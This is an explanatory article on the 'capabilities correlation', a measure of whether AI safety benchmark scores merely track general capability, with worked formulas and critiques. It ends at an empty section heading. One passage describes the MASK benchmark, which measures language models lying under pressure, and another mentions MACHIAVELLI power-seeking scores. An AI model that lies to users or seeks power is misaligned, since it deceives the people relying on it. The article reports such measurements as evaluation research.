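# Capabilities correlation as a test of AI safety benchmarks: how to measure it and how to read it

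## What is a capabilities correlation for?

A capabilities correlation measures how closely models' scores on an AI safety benchmark track their general capability. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that its designers offer as a measure of some safety property, such as honesty or the refusal of harmful requests. General capability here means performance across many tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. The correlation compares how the same models rank on each, and it ranges from -1 to +1. Near +1, more capable models almost always score as safer. Near 0, capability is a poor guide to the safety score. A negative value means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

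In July 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues proposed the capabilities correlation in *Safetywashing*. They wanted a way to find benchmarks on which a model can look safer merely by being more capable. The group came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and five universities. They published the work later that year at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

### A rising truthfulness score

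*Llama 2* (2023) reports how Meta's second family of language models scored on several safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA score was the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative. The model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) scored 33.29, the 13 billion model 41.86, the 34 billion model 43.45 and the 70 billion model 50.18.

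A developer with figures like these could easily claim that its largest model was also its safest so far, at least on truthfulness, and every number it cited would be correct. Meta did not make that claim about size, and it warned that benchmarks give only a partial view of what a model does in the world.

Such an announcement doesn't explain why the score rose. A model that has absorbed more facts will get more of these questions right, just as it would get more geography questions right. A model with better training against asserting falsehoods would also improve, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Safety training can't explain the 17-point rise on TruthfulQA in Meta's table, because all four models were base models, which Meta had so far trained only to predict text. Meta had not yet trained them as chat models, which learn to follow instructions and hold a conversation,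 or given them its safety training. In that training, annotators wrote hostile prompts along with safe answers for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's answers, and Meta used their choices to train it further.

ToxiGen, a second safety test in the same table, shows no such trend. It measures the percentage of a model's outputs that count as toxic, so lower is better. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 21.25, 26.10, 21.19 and 24.60. If we use size as a stand-in for capability, TruthfulQA has a rank correlation of +1 with capability, because its scores put the four models in the same order as size does. ToxiGen, with its scores reversed so that higher means safer, has a correlation of 0. Four models from one family are far too few to characterise either test. The full method makes the same kind of comparison with dozens of models and a better measure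 of capability than size.

These correlations describe differences between models. They don't show how one model changes when its developer modifies it, but a Meta experiment offers some evidence. Meta trained six variants of the same base model on the same helpfulness data, about 0.9 million examples, and added between none and all of roughly 0.1 million safety examples. Safety scores improved markedly as the share of safety data grew, while average helpfulness stayed level. Greater general capability is unlikely to explain the gain, because the variants all started from the same base model. The evidence is limited, because Meta measured both safety and helpfulness with its own scoring models, and the variants with more safety data also refused more harmless requests.

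A metric can be sound for comparing techniques on a single model but misleading for comparing different models. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives its answers and what turns out to be correct. Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its rate of success, when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Across different models, it mostly tracks accuracy. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) state the general principle from testing theory that a test's validity depends on how its scores are used.

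### How safety tests differ from ordinary ones

Although safety and capability are different things, safety tests need checking against capability, partly because of the format they inherited. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, describes a traditional benchmark as a dataset joined to a metric that reduces performance to one score, often with a leaderboard on which the highest scorer counts as the state of the art. Researchers developed that practice to make systems more capable. Safety benchmarks use the same format to measure what harm a system might do.

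A more capable model is not necessarily safer. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but Yu and colleagues point out that an evaluator may judge it less safe because it could produce harmful material that GPT-2 cannot, such as help with weapon design. The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model, since the chemistry knowledge that makes it a useful tutor is also available to people who want to cause harm.

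Capability can therefore raise or lower a safety score. More knowledgeable models will tend to score higher on a test that rewards true answers and lower on one that penalises hazardous knowledge. The comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-2 is conceptual, not based on measurements of the two models, and it concerns what a model could do. GPT-5 might well score higher on a test of refusals, since OpenAI never trained GPT-2 to refuse anything. One has to run a given benchmark to find out whether more capable models score higher or lower on it.

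Entanglement with capability is only one of the problems a safety benchmark can have. Of the 210 benchmarks in the same review, 170 tested only for risks that their designers had defined in advance, and 166 relied mainly or wholly on the rate of a binary outcome, such as pass or fail, which ignores how severe a failure would be. A benchmark can have both of these faults whatever its correlation with capability.

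### Safetywashing and differential progress

The term "safetywashing", which appears in the title of the 2024 paper, is older than the statistic. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. Scholl worried that as the field of AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to present their projects as more helpful to it than they were. The analogy is imperfect. As a commenter on *beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected, an outsider can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show that a company is getting it wrong.

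Ren and colleagues tried to supply part of the missing yardstick. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They also use it for cases where people treat a technique as safety research even though it improves a model's safety no more than its other properties. Neither kind requires an intent to deceive. They attribute some safetywashing to corporate public relations, but also some to researchers who word grant applications to suit safety funders, and to a habit of counting whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety work.

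They contrast this with differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that raise a system's safety properties disproportionately, relative to its other attributes. Their illustration comes from ordinary computing, where people can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as intertwined as capability and safety are in AI, a manufacturer could sell a mere speed-up as security research. Moving Llama 2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters is a general improvement, and the higher TruthfulQA score doesn't show that it is differential. The experiment with safety data comes closer to differential progress, since one score rose and the other stayed the same.

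A larger model that repeats fewer falsehoods may still be a real improvement for its users, which is consistent with the definition. The objection is to counting an improvement as safety work when normal development would have brought it anyway, especially when the same growth in capability makes the model more useful for causing harm. Ren and colleagues argue that if a problem shrinks by itself as developers train larger models, safety researchers would do better to work on problems that will persist. A correlation across existing models gives a first indication of which problems those are.

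### Measurement in place of argument

According to Ren and colleagues, nobody had measured capabilities correlations across a wide range of safety benchmarks before 2024. They describe two older ways of choosing what to work on. Researchers could reason backwards from large-scale risks to research problems, or they could look for faults in present systems and try to patch them. Either approach can lead to a problem that better general capability would have solved.

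Their paper sets out opposing arguments for several research areas to show that such reasoning settles little. For adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand inputs crafted to make it fail, one argument for treating it as separate from capability is that tolerating poison better does not make a person more intelligent. The opposing argument is that a superintelligent system would be unlikely to fall for trivial tricks, so the problem will go away with scale. Both sound reasonable. When the group measured the benchmarks, scores on several older tests built from difficult or altered text tracked capability, while scores on tests built on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) did not. People defend both kinds of test with much the same arguments.

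The paper concludes from cases like this that intuitive arguments predict the correlations poorly. It also calls alignment theory, by which it means top-down reasoning, counterproductive as a guide to machine-learning research. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. One of the paper's authors wrote the arguments on both sides, under headings that already called them dubious. Comparing these arguments with the measured correlations shows that a plausible argument is no substitute for a measurement. It does not show how often well-informed researchers would guess the correlations correctly, or how useful their reasoning is for foreseeing problems that no benchmark yet covers. The paper does leave room for speculation about such problems.

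The jangle fallacy is the mistake of believing that two measures capture different things because they have different names, when both pick up the same underlying factor. One example involves BBQ, a bias benchmark with two parts. In the first, the text leaves the answer open, so a model may fall back on a stereotype. In the second, the text supplies the answer, so the task is largely reading comprehension. The designers clearly presented the second part as a contrast to the first, but as Ren and colleagues point out, Google DeepMind reported results from the second part as safety metrics for its Gemma models.

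The reverse mistake, using one name for several different things, is called the jingle fallacy, and it may be just as common in this field. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of fifty-six benchmarks, checked whether tests with the same label rank models in the same way. Tests with the same capability label generally did, but correlations among tests that shared a label such as refusal, bias or safety detection were often near zero or negative. The study does not take this as evidence that the tests are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several aspects that don't correlate with each other. However, readers can learn little from a developer's report of a better "bias" score unless they know which test produced it.

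### Three recommendations

In the first of their three closing recommendations, Ren and colleagues say that anyone who introduces a new safety evaluation should measure and report its capabilities correlation. A reader of the imagined announcement about truthfulness would then at least know whether larger and better models usually score higher on that test.

Ren and colleagues also want designers to build benchmarks around safety properties that do not simply rise with capability. They think it would be too weak to rely on norms for using existing tests more carefully, such as holding the model constant when comparing safety techniques. As evidence, they note that early research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. Their evidence is mixed, because they also note that holding the model constant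 is common practice in research on detecting inputs unlike the training data.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later applied the advice to honesty. It gives a model a scenario with a reason to say something false about a factual matter, then asks about the same matter several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. Accuracy is agreement between the neutral answer and the facts. A lie is a statement under pressure that contradicts the neutral answer, so a model can be mistaken without counting as dishonest. Across 27 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.873 with training compute, while the honesty score had a correlation of -0.599. The honesty score is therefore still moderately correlated with compute, and it is lenient because it penalizes lies but not evasive answers. Still, a developer could not expect to raise it just by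 training a larger model of the same kind.

The last recommendation is that developers should not claim a model is safer unless they have made differential progress, and should not cite benchmarks that closely track capability as evidence of safety. The definition of differential progress gives no threshold for how disproportionate an improvement must be, so a developer who makes the claim still has to argue for it. Ren and colleagues add that the field should reassess its benchmarks regularly as training methods change. The relationship between model size and score can change, as it did on TruthfulQA. Larger models did worse in early tests because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, and the trend reversed only with still larger models.

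## How is a capabilities correlation computed?

To compute a capabilities correlation, a benchmark designer needs two scores for every model in the panel (the set of models tested). These are the model's score on the safety benchmark and a capabilities score, which combines its results on a dozen or so ordinary tests into a single number.

Ren and colleagues describe the procedure in a preprint and in the NeurIPS proceedings, and the two descriptions differ in ways that can change a result. The steps and figures below come from the preprint unless otherwise noted.

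### From test results to a matrix

The capabilities score starts from an m × b matrix, with one row for each of the m models and one column for each of the b capability benchmarks. For chat models, Ren and colleagues used 26 models and 12 benchmarks. Three mainly test knowledge (MMLU, MedQA and ARC Challenge), two test mathematics (MATH and GSM8K), and the other seven test common sense, reading and reasoning.

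Every model needs a score on every benchmark, which is one reason the panel contains only models that anyone can download. Many of the benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers, and these are hard to obtain from a closed model. To place OpenAI's GPT-4o on the scale, Ren and colleagues left out two benchmarks, BBH and LAMBADA, and recomputed the scores of all the other models.

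Missing results matter less if the aim is only to see how benchmarks relate to each other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculates a rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. It reports a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. But the correlations for different pairs can be based on different models, and a model with missing results still lacks the complete row needed to calculate its score.

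The next step is to standardise each column. If x_ij is the raw result of model i on benchmark j, and x̄_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of that column, the standardised result is

z_ij = (x_ij − x̄_j) / s_j

Each column now has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the panel's average. Without this step, a benchmark with scores from 5% to 80% would count for far more than one with scores from 70% to 85%.

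Standardising also makes the scores relative to the panel of models. If the designer adds a strong model, the averages rise and every other model's score changes. Ren and colleagues scored base and chat models separately, so the 4.47 for the base version of Llama-3 70B and the 4.58 for its chat version are on different scales. The difference doesn't show that chat training made the model more capable.

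### The first principal component

Ren and colleagues turn each model's b standardised results into one number by taking a weighted sum rather than a simple average, with weights from principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the set of weights that spreads the models' scores out as far as possible. Since larger weights would always give a larger spread, PCA requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1.

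The calculation goes through a b × b matrix C, which holds the correlation between every pair of capability benchmarks. The weights are the vector v that satisfies

C v = λ v

for the largest possible number λ. In the language of linear algebra, v is the leading eigenvector of C and λ is its eigenvalue. The capabilities score of model i is then

capabilities score_i = z_i1 v_1 + z_i2 v_2 + … + z_ib v_b

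The ratio λ/b is the share of the variation across all b benchmarks that this one number accounts for. Ren and colleagues report a share of 70.8% for chat models and 78.3% for base models. Whether that is enough to call the number "general capability" is a separate question.

A simplified case shows where a figure like 70.8% comes from. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the weights would all be equal and λ would be 1 + (b − 1)r. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks for chat models. With b = 12, λ is then 8.43 and the share is 70.2%. The reported 70.8% is only slightly higher, so the actual weights can't be far from equal, and a plain average of the standardised results should rank the models in almost the same order.

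PCA doesn't determine the sign of the component. If v satisfies the equation, so does −v, and software may return either one. With the wrong sign, the weakest model would have the highest capabilities score, and every capabilities correlation would change sign. To prevent this, one can check that benchmarks on which higher is better have positive weights, and multiply v by −1 if they don't. The scores that Ren and colleagues report have the correct sign, with Mixtral 8x22B at the top of the chat models and Qwen-1.5 0.5B at the bottom.

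The two versions of the paper differ on how to fill in the matrix C. The usual choice is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of results follow a straight line. The main text of the preprint seems to describe ordinary PCA on standardised results, which uses Pearson correlations, but the appendix mentions Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the models, as an intermediate step. In the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues take the weights from the Spearman matrix, because outliers can distort Pearson correlations, and then apply them to the standardised results.

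Outliers are a reasonable concern for this panel. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which scores −7.56, accounts for about a quarter of the total squared spread of the 26 chat models' capabilities scores. Replacing the scores with ranks reduces its share to 11%.

The printed scores are consistent with a PCA on Spearman correlations. In ordinary PCA, the variance of the finished scores equals λ. A share of 70.8% over 12 benchmarks implies a λ of 8.5, but the 26 chat scores have a variance of about 8.8, or 9.2 when dividing by 25 instead of 26. We would expect this kind of mismatch if λ came from ranks. If so, the 70.8% describes variation in the models' rankings on the benchmarks, not in their actual results.

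### Making higher mean safer

The safety score must also be oriented so that higher means safer. Developers of jailbreak tests usually report the share of attacks that succeed, so Ren and colleagues used the share that failed. On WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making biological, chemical or cyber weapons, they inverted the accuracy so that models that know less score higher. Subtracting a result from 1 or putting a minus sign in front of it has the same effect, since both reverse the order of the models.

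A mistake at this step is easy to make and hard to spot. MACHIAVELLI is a set of text-based adventure games in which a model can choose to seek power or cause harm. Ren and colleagues report capabilities correlations for its three measures in a preprint and a NeurIPS version, both of which define positive values as safer. The NeurIPS version gives 0.46, 0.48 and 0.55, and concludes that power-seeking decreases as models become more capable. The preprint gives −0.46, −0.50 and −0.53 for the same measures, which would mean the opposite.

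One of the two versions probably has its scores reversed. They use slightly different panels and capability benchmarks, but that would hardly produce correlations so close in size with opposite signs. The correlations alone don't show which version is wrong, so anyone publishing such a figure should also say how a model with the best possible safety score would behave, and how one with the worst would.

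### Spearman's ρ

With both scores in hand, the designer ranks the models from most to least capable and from most to least safe. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. If R_i is the capability rank of model i, S_i is its safety rank, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages of the ranks, then

ρ = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[Σ(R_i − R̄)² × Σ(S_i − S̄)²]

When no two models tie, this simplifies to

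ρ = 1 − 6 Σd_i² / [m(m² − 1)]

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of model i.

The table below applies the formula to eight of the chat models. The capabilities scores come from Ren and colleagues, but the safety ranks are invented. Rank 1 is the most capable or the safest model.

| Model | Capabilities score | Capability rank | Safety rank, case A | d², case A | Safety rank, case B | d², case B |
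|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 4.85 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1.10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.72 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.54 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Gemma-1.1 2B Instruct | −4.07 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
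| Sum | | | | 8 | | 36 |

In case A, each model's safety rank is one place away from its capability rank. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.905. More capable models almost always score as safer.

In case B, Llama-2 7B moves from fifth place to first on safety, and the four models ahead of it each drop one place. The sum is now 36, of which Llama-2 7B contributes 25, and ρ = 1 − 216/504 = 0.571. This is quite possible in practice, since a small model could rank first on a refusal test if its developer had trained it heavily to refuse.

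Models often tie when a benchmark is too easy. Ren and colleagues found that most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral beliefs. Tied models are usually each given the average of the places they occupy. Suppose the six most capable models in the table all had a perfect safety score, while the last two kept their ranks from case A. The six would share places 1 to 6, so each would have rank 3.5. The full formula then gives a ρ of 0.733. The short formula, which assumes no ties, would give 0.768, so the full formula, or software that applies it, is safer.

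One advantage of using ranks is that ρ is +1 whenever the safety score always rises with capability, even if it rises steeply among weak models and only slightly among strong ones. An extreme score from a single model also can't distort ρ as much as it can distort a Pearson correlation. Rescaling the scores doesn't change ρ because it leaves the order of the models unchanged, so the preprint's standardisation of the safety scores has no effect on the result.

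Because ρ is computed from ranks, it doesn't show how far apart the models are. Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B are 0.18 apart in capability, and Gemma 2B and Qwen 0.5B are 3.49 apart, yet each pair is separated by one rank. Nor does ρ show whether more capable models score much better on safety or only slightly better. A benchmark on which the best model scores 71% and the worst 70% can have the same ρ as one on which they score 95% and 20%. For this reason, Ren and colleagues also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score changes as capability rises. They note, for instance, that MACHIAVELLI scores changed little from model to model.

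### Training compute in place of the capabilities score

The compute correlation uses the same formula for ρ, but ranks the models by the amount of computation that went into training them. It therefore needs no capability benchmarks and no PCA. Where a public estimate existed, Ren and colleagues used it. Otherwise they used a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

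The result is a number of arithmetic operations. The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token (a word or part of a word) and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Compute is a better stand-in for capability than parameter count when developers train models on very different amounts of text. Meta trained Llama-2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion, which works out to 7.2 × 10²³. The chat versions of these models have almost the same capabilities score, 1.21 and 1.10, although Llama-2 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters.

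Mixture-of-experts models, such as DBRX in the panel, use only some of their parameters for each token. Counting all of DBRX's parameters in the approximation gives an estimate several times higher than counting only the active ones, and that can change its rank. The factor of 6 wouldn't affect the ranks if every estimate came from the formula, but it can when some come from other sources.

Compute and capability are closely correlated in these panels, with a rank correlation of 0.965 for base models, so a benchmark's correlations with the two are usually similar. Across chat models, the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA has a capabilities correlation of 0.812 and a compute correlation of 0.831. The two correlations differ more for CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, where they are 0.285 and 0.028.

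Such gaps are hard to interpret because Ren and colleagues had compute estimates for only 21 of the 26 chat models. Part of the difference may come from the five missing models. Recalculating the capabilities correlation on the same 21 models would show whether it does.

### Calibration and vision tests

The published calibration figures are not capabilities correlations in the strict sense, because Ren and colleagues correlated each model's calibration with its accuracy on the same dataset. They subtracted each calibration measure from 1 so that higher meant better. Across chat models on MMLU, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. The root mean square calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and success, had a correlation of 0.201.

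Accuracy on the same questions measures capabilities more narrowly than a score built from twelve benchmarks. It is also more closely tied to the Brier score, which improves directly when a model gets more of those questions right. Correlations with these two measures should not be ranked together without a note.

In the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues plotted the Brier score against the capabilities score and reported that chat models became slightly worse as capability rose. This can't be true of the same models and questions that gave the correlation of 0.955 between the Brier score and MMLU accuracy. In the preprint, MMLU accuracy has a correlation of 0.832 with the capabilities score. Together, these two figures imply a correlation of at least 0.63 between the Brier score and the capabilities score. The two versions must therefore differ in the questions, the models or the orientation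 of the Brier score, as well as in the measure of capability.

For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They did not need PCA because this was a single benchmark. One of the safety tests was ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Its correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.979.

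In the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues calculated the capabilities score for vision from ImageNet-A and a companion dataset, ImageNet-O. The other version instead uses the same photographs as a safety test.

### What a replicator has to state

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is also classified differently in the two versions. In the NeurIPS version, it is one of 14 benchmarks in the capabilities score. In the preprint, Ren and colleagues treat it as a safety benchmark because its designers proposed it for experiments on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The preprint reports a capabilities correlation of 0.777 for GPQA.

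If a benchmark is part of the score it is compared with, the correlation is partly a correlation of the benchmark with itself. This inflates the result more when the score contains fewer other benchmarks. Suppose again that every pair of benchmarks has a Pearson correlation of 0.675. A benchmark would then have a correlation of 0.807 with a score built from 13 others, and adding it to the score as the fourteenth would raise this to 0.836. If the score contained only one other benchmark, adding the tested one would raise the correlation from 0.675 to 0.915. The simplest rule is to leave the tested benchmark out of the score and say so.

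A designer can use an existing index instead of computing a new principal component. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. The rule about overlap still applies, since the tested benchmark may be among the 39.

The choice of capability benchmarks can matter even without any overlap. For the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues recalculated the capabilities score from subsets of the benchmarks. Multiple-choice TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.611 with a score based on mathematics, 0.770 with one based on common sense and 0.860 with one based on knowledge. Reporting only the mathematics correlation would therefore make TruthfulQA look considerably more distinct from capability than reporting only the knowledge correlation. For CrowS-Pairs, the correlations with the same three scores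 were 0.311, 0.363 and −0.023. The correlations for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat an answer the user prefers, varied much less, from −0.575 to −0.686.

Ren and colleagues also removed one capability benchmark at a time and recalculated the scores. For the five models whose scores changed most, they measured the shift with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Removing any one benchmark had at most a small effect on base models. Chat models were more sensitive, and removing BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, had a medium effect on them.

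This check is less informative than it looks, because scores can shift without changing the order of the models, and ρ depends only on that order. Percentage changes can also mislead, because a small change to a score near zero is a large percentage. Falcon 40B and Gemma 7B stood out when the group removed MATH from the base models' score, but their scores in the preprint are close to zero (−0.28 and −0.40). A more direct test would recalculate each safety benchmark's capabilities correlation after each removal and report the range.

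The set of models behind each correlation also needs to be reported carefully. The NeurIPS version covers 22 chat models and 24 base models, while the preprint covers 26 and 27. For calibration of image classifiers, the preprint's main text mentions 44 models but its appendix lists 27. Designers should therefore publish the full list of models, with both scores for each, so that others can recompute ρ or try a different capabilities score.

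## What does the capabilities score measure?

A capabilities score combines a model's results on whatever benchmarks the designer chose, so calling it "general capability" is an interpretation. Ren and colleagues used the twelve benchmarks in this table. The last two columns give each benchmark's rank correlation with the combined score.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Base models | Chat models |
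|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.931 | 0.832 |
| MedQA | Answer medical exam questions | 0.947 | 0.897 |
| ARC Challenge | Answer school science questions | 0.955 | 0.838 |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 0.844 | 0.615 |
| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems told in words | 0.866 | 0.807 |
| LogiQA | Draw logical conclusions from a short passage | 0.860 | 0.861 |
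| BBH | Complete a collection of difficult reasoning tasks | 0.814 | 0.802 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a scene | 0.937 | 0.849 |
| WinoGrande | Work out what an ambiguous sentence refers to | 0.921 | 0.887 |
| PIQA | Choose the sensible way to do a physical task | 0.896 | 0.889 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 0.814 | 0.878 |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 0.728 | 0.804 |

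All of these tests use short pieces of text, and most are multiple choice. None requires the model to write a program, use a tool, interpret an image or work on a task over many steps. Two models could differ greatly in those skills and still have the same capabilities score.

Across chat models, the correlations between pairs of benchmarks average 0.675, with a standard deviation of 0.143. If the 66 correlations are roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of them lie between 0.53 and 0.82.

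Among the benchmarks that make up the capabilities score for chat models, MATH has the lowest correlation with the score. Its correlation is 0.615, which is low for a benchmark that is part of the score. Squaring it gives 0.38, so the score accounts for about 38% of the variation in how chat models rank on competition mathematics. For base models, LAMBADA has the lowest correlation.

The ranking of the chat models also contains some surprises. Qwen-1.5 72B Chat scores 0.76, below Llama-3 8B Instruct (1.10), which has a ninth of the parameters, and below the smaller Qwen-1.5 32B Chat (0.93). Among base models, Qwen-1.5 72B is well ahead of Llama-3 8B, at 2.14 against 0.43. The largest Qwen model, with 110 billion parameters, ranks second among the base models but seventh among the chat models. Qwen's chat training may have made its models worse at these tests, or the way of testing may suit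 some chat models better than others. Either way, the score measures how well a model does on these benchmarks in this format, which may not match how capable it is in conversation.

### Why one component dominates

A first component that covers 70.8% of the variation for chat models and 78.3% for base models sounds like evidence of a single underlying ability. For the most part, though, it restates the average correlation between the benchmarks. The 70.2% calculated earlier for twelve equally correlated benchmarks is in fact the lowest share possible with an average of 0.675, however much the individual correlations vary. To see why, give each of the b benchmarks the same weight, 1/√b. The variance of the weighted sum is then

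[b + b(b − 1)r̄] / b = 1 + (b − 1)r̄

where r̄ is the average correlation. Since PCA maximises this variance, λ can't be smaller than this. If all the correlations are positive, it also follows that all the weights have the same sign. Anyone who knows that the benchmarks correlate positively with each other can therefore predict a large first component to which they all contribute.

Very different correlation structures can give the first component the same share of the variation. Suppose the twelve benchmarks fall into two groups of six that test two different abilities, with a correlation of 0.85 between benchmarks in the same group and 0.53 between benchmarks in different groups. The average correlation is still about 0.675, and the first component still accounts for about 70% of the variation. The difference would show up in the second component, which would account for 17% of the variation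 here but less than 3% if all the correlations were equal.

Even a small second component doesn't prove that models have one general ability. Suppose models have 1,000 unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws equally on a random 675 of them. Any two benchmarks would share about 456 skills, which would give them a correlation of about 0.675. The first component would again account for about 70% of the variance, and the others would be small, only because the benchmarks test overlapping sets of skills.

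A third possibility is that the benchmark scores share a cause outside the model's abilities. A developer with more computing power and more training text can improve a model's knowledge, arithmetic and reading at once. Scores on all three would then rise together across models even if each skill depended on separate mechanisms inside the network.

### One general factor or several?

Psychologists have long debated the same question about people. Those who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, and a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation. To look for such factors, psychologists use factor analysis, which resembles PCA but makes room for error. It assumes that

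x = Lf + e

where x is a list of one model's benchmark results, f contains its levels on a few hidden factors, and L contains the loadings, which specify how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. The last term, e, covers everything else, such as measurement error and skills that only one benchmark needs.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied this method to 591 models from a public leaderboard, after removing near-copies from an initial 3,862. The twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests taken by people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Adding a weaker factor for knowledge and reading gave a good fit. The general factor alone did not fit well, and the structure they had expected from a standard theory of human intelligence, with four narrower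 abilities beneath the general factor, gave no interpretable solution.

Ilić and Gignac's choice of tests helped to produce this result. Nine of the twelve were parts of MMLU, and the three that measured specialised knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. They accept that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. The tests from outside MMLU were GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, so all twelve tests came from benchmarks that are also in the 2024 capabilities score.

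Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used a broader set of tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation in 27 tasks. With only 29 models, the fit was poor, at 0.70 on a standard index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

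Three factors can be compatible with one general factor, because factors that correlate can themselves share a common factor. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. Whether there are three factors or one matters more when developers change models in ways that raise one ability and lower another. Models trained to follow instructions did better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50). LAMBADA also tests word prediction, so an otherwise better chat model could score lower on it.

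Burnell and colleagues included TruthfulQA and BBQ among their 27 tasks, and both loaded almost entirely on the reasoning factor. Two benchmarks that Ren and colleagues count as safety tests therefore helped define a capability. The label "reasoning" is also debatable, because TruthfulQA correlated more closely with knowledge than with mathematics in Ren and colleagues' 2024 work on safetywashing. The two groups tested different models, which may explain the difference, but factor names are also researchers' interpretations.

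Other researchers have used components for prediction without interpreting them. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied PCA to seven benchmarks and 77 models. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the first component accounted for about 80% of the variation and the first three for 96.7%. Ruan and his co-authors then used the components to predict results on other, more complex tasks, including for models stronger than those they had fitted. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on training compute or parameter count, and using three components worked best. The second and third components therefore seem to carry some useful information, even though they account for much less of the variation than the first.

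### Is the general factor just size?

In the same master's thesis, Kearns argues that the dominant factor is a proxy for model size. In a conventional factor analysis of 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, and it tracked the logarithm of the parameter count fairly closely (R² = 0.474). Kearns then included size in the analysis and converted the accuracies to a logistic scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. With these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

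The results don't show that model size was responsible for the split. The shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, when Kearns changed the scale of the scores without adjusting for size. So the number of large factors depends partly on the scale used for the scores. Performance on different tasks also remained correlated after Kearns subtracted what parameter count predicted, though the average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect model scale, since parameter count doesn't include the amount of training text.

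The factors also predict results on tasks left out of the analysis better than size alone does, which suggests that they contain more than size. When Kearns predicted the results of the best models, the average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using the new factors. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

This criticism matters more for measuring intelligence than for detecting safetywashing. Even if the capabilities score largely measures scale, it can still help identify safety benchmarks on which models would improve anyway as they grow. But a high correlation wouldn't then show that a safety benchmark tests reasoning or knowledge, since scale could have raised the capabilities score and the safety score separately.

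### Newer factor analyses

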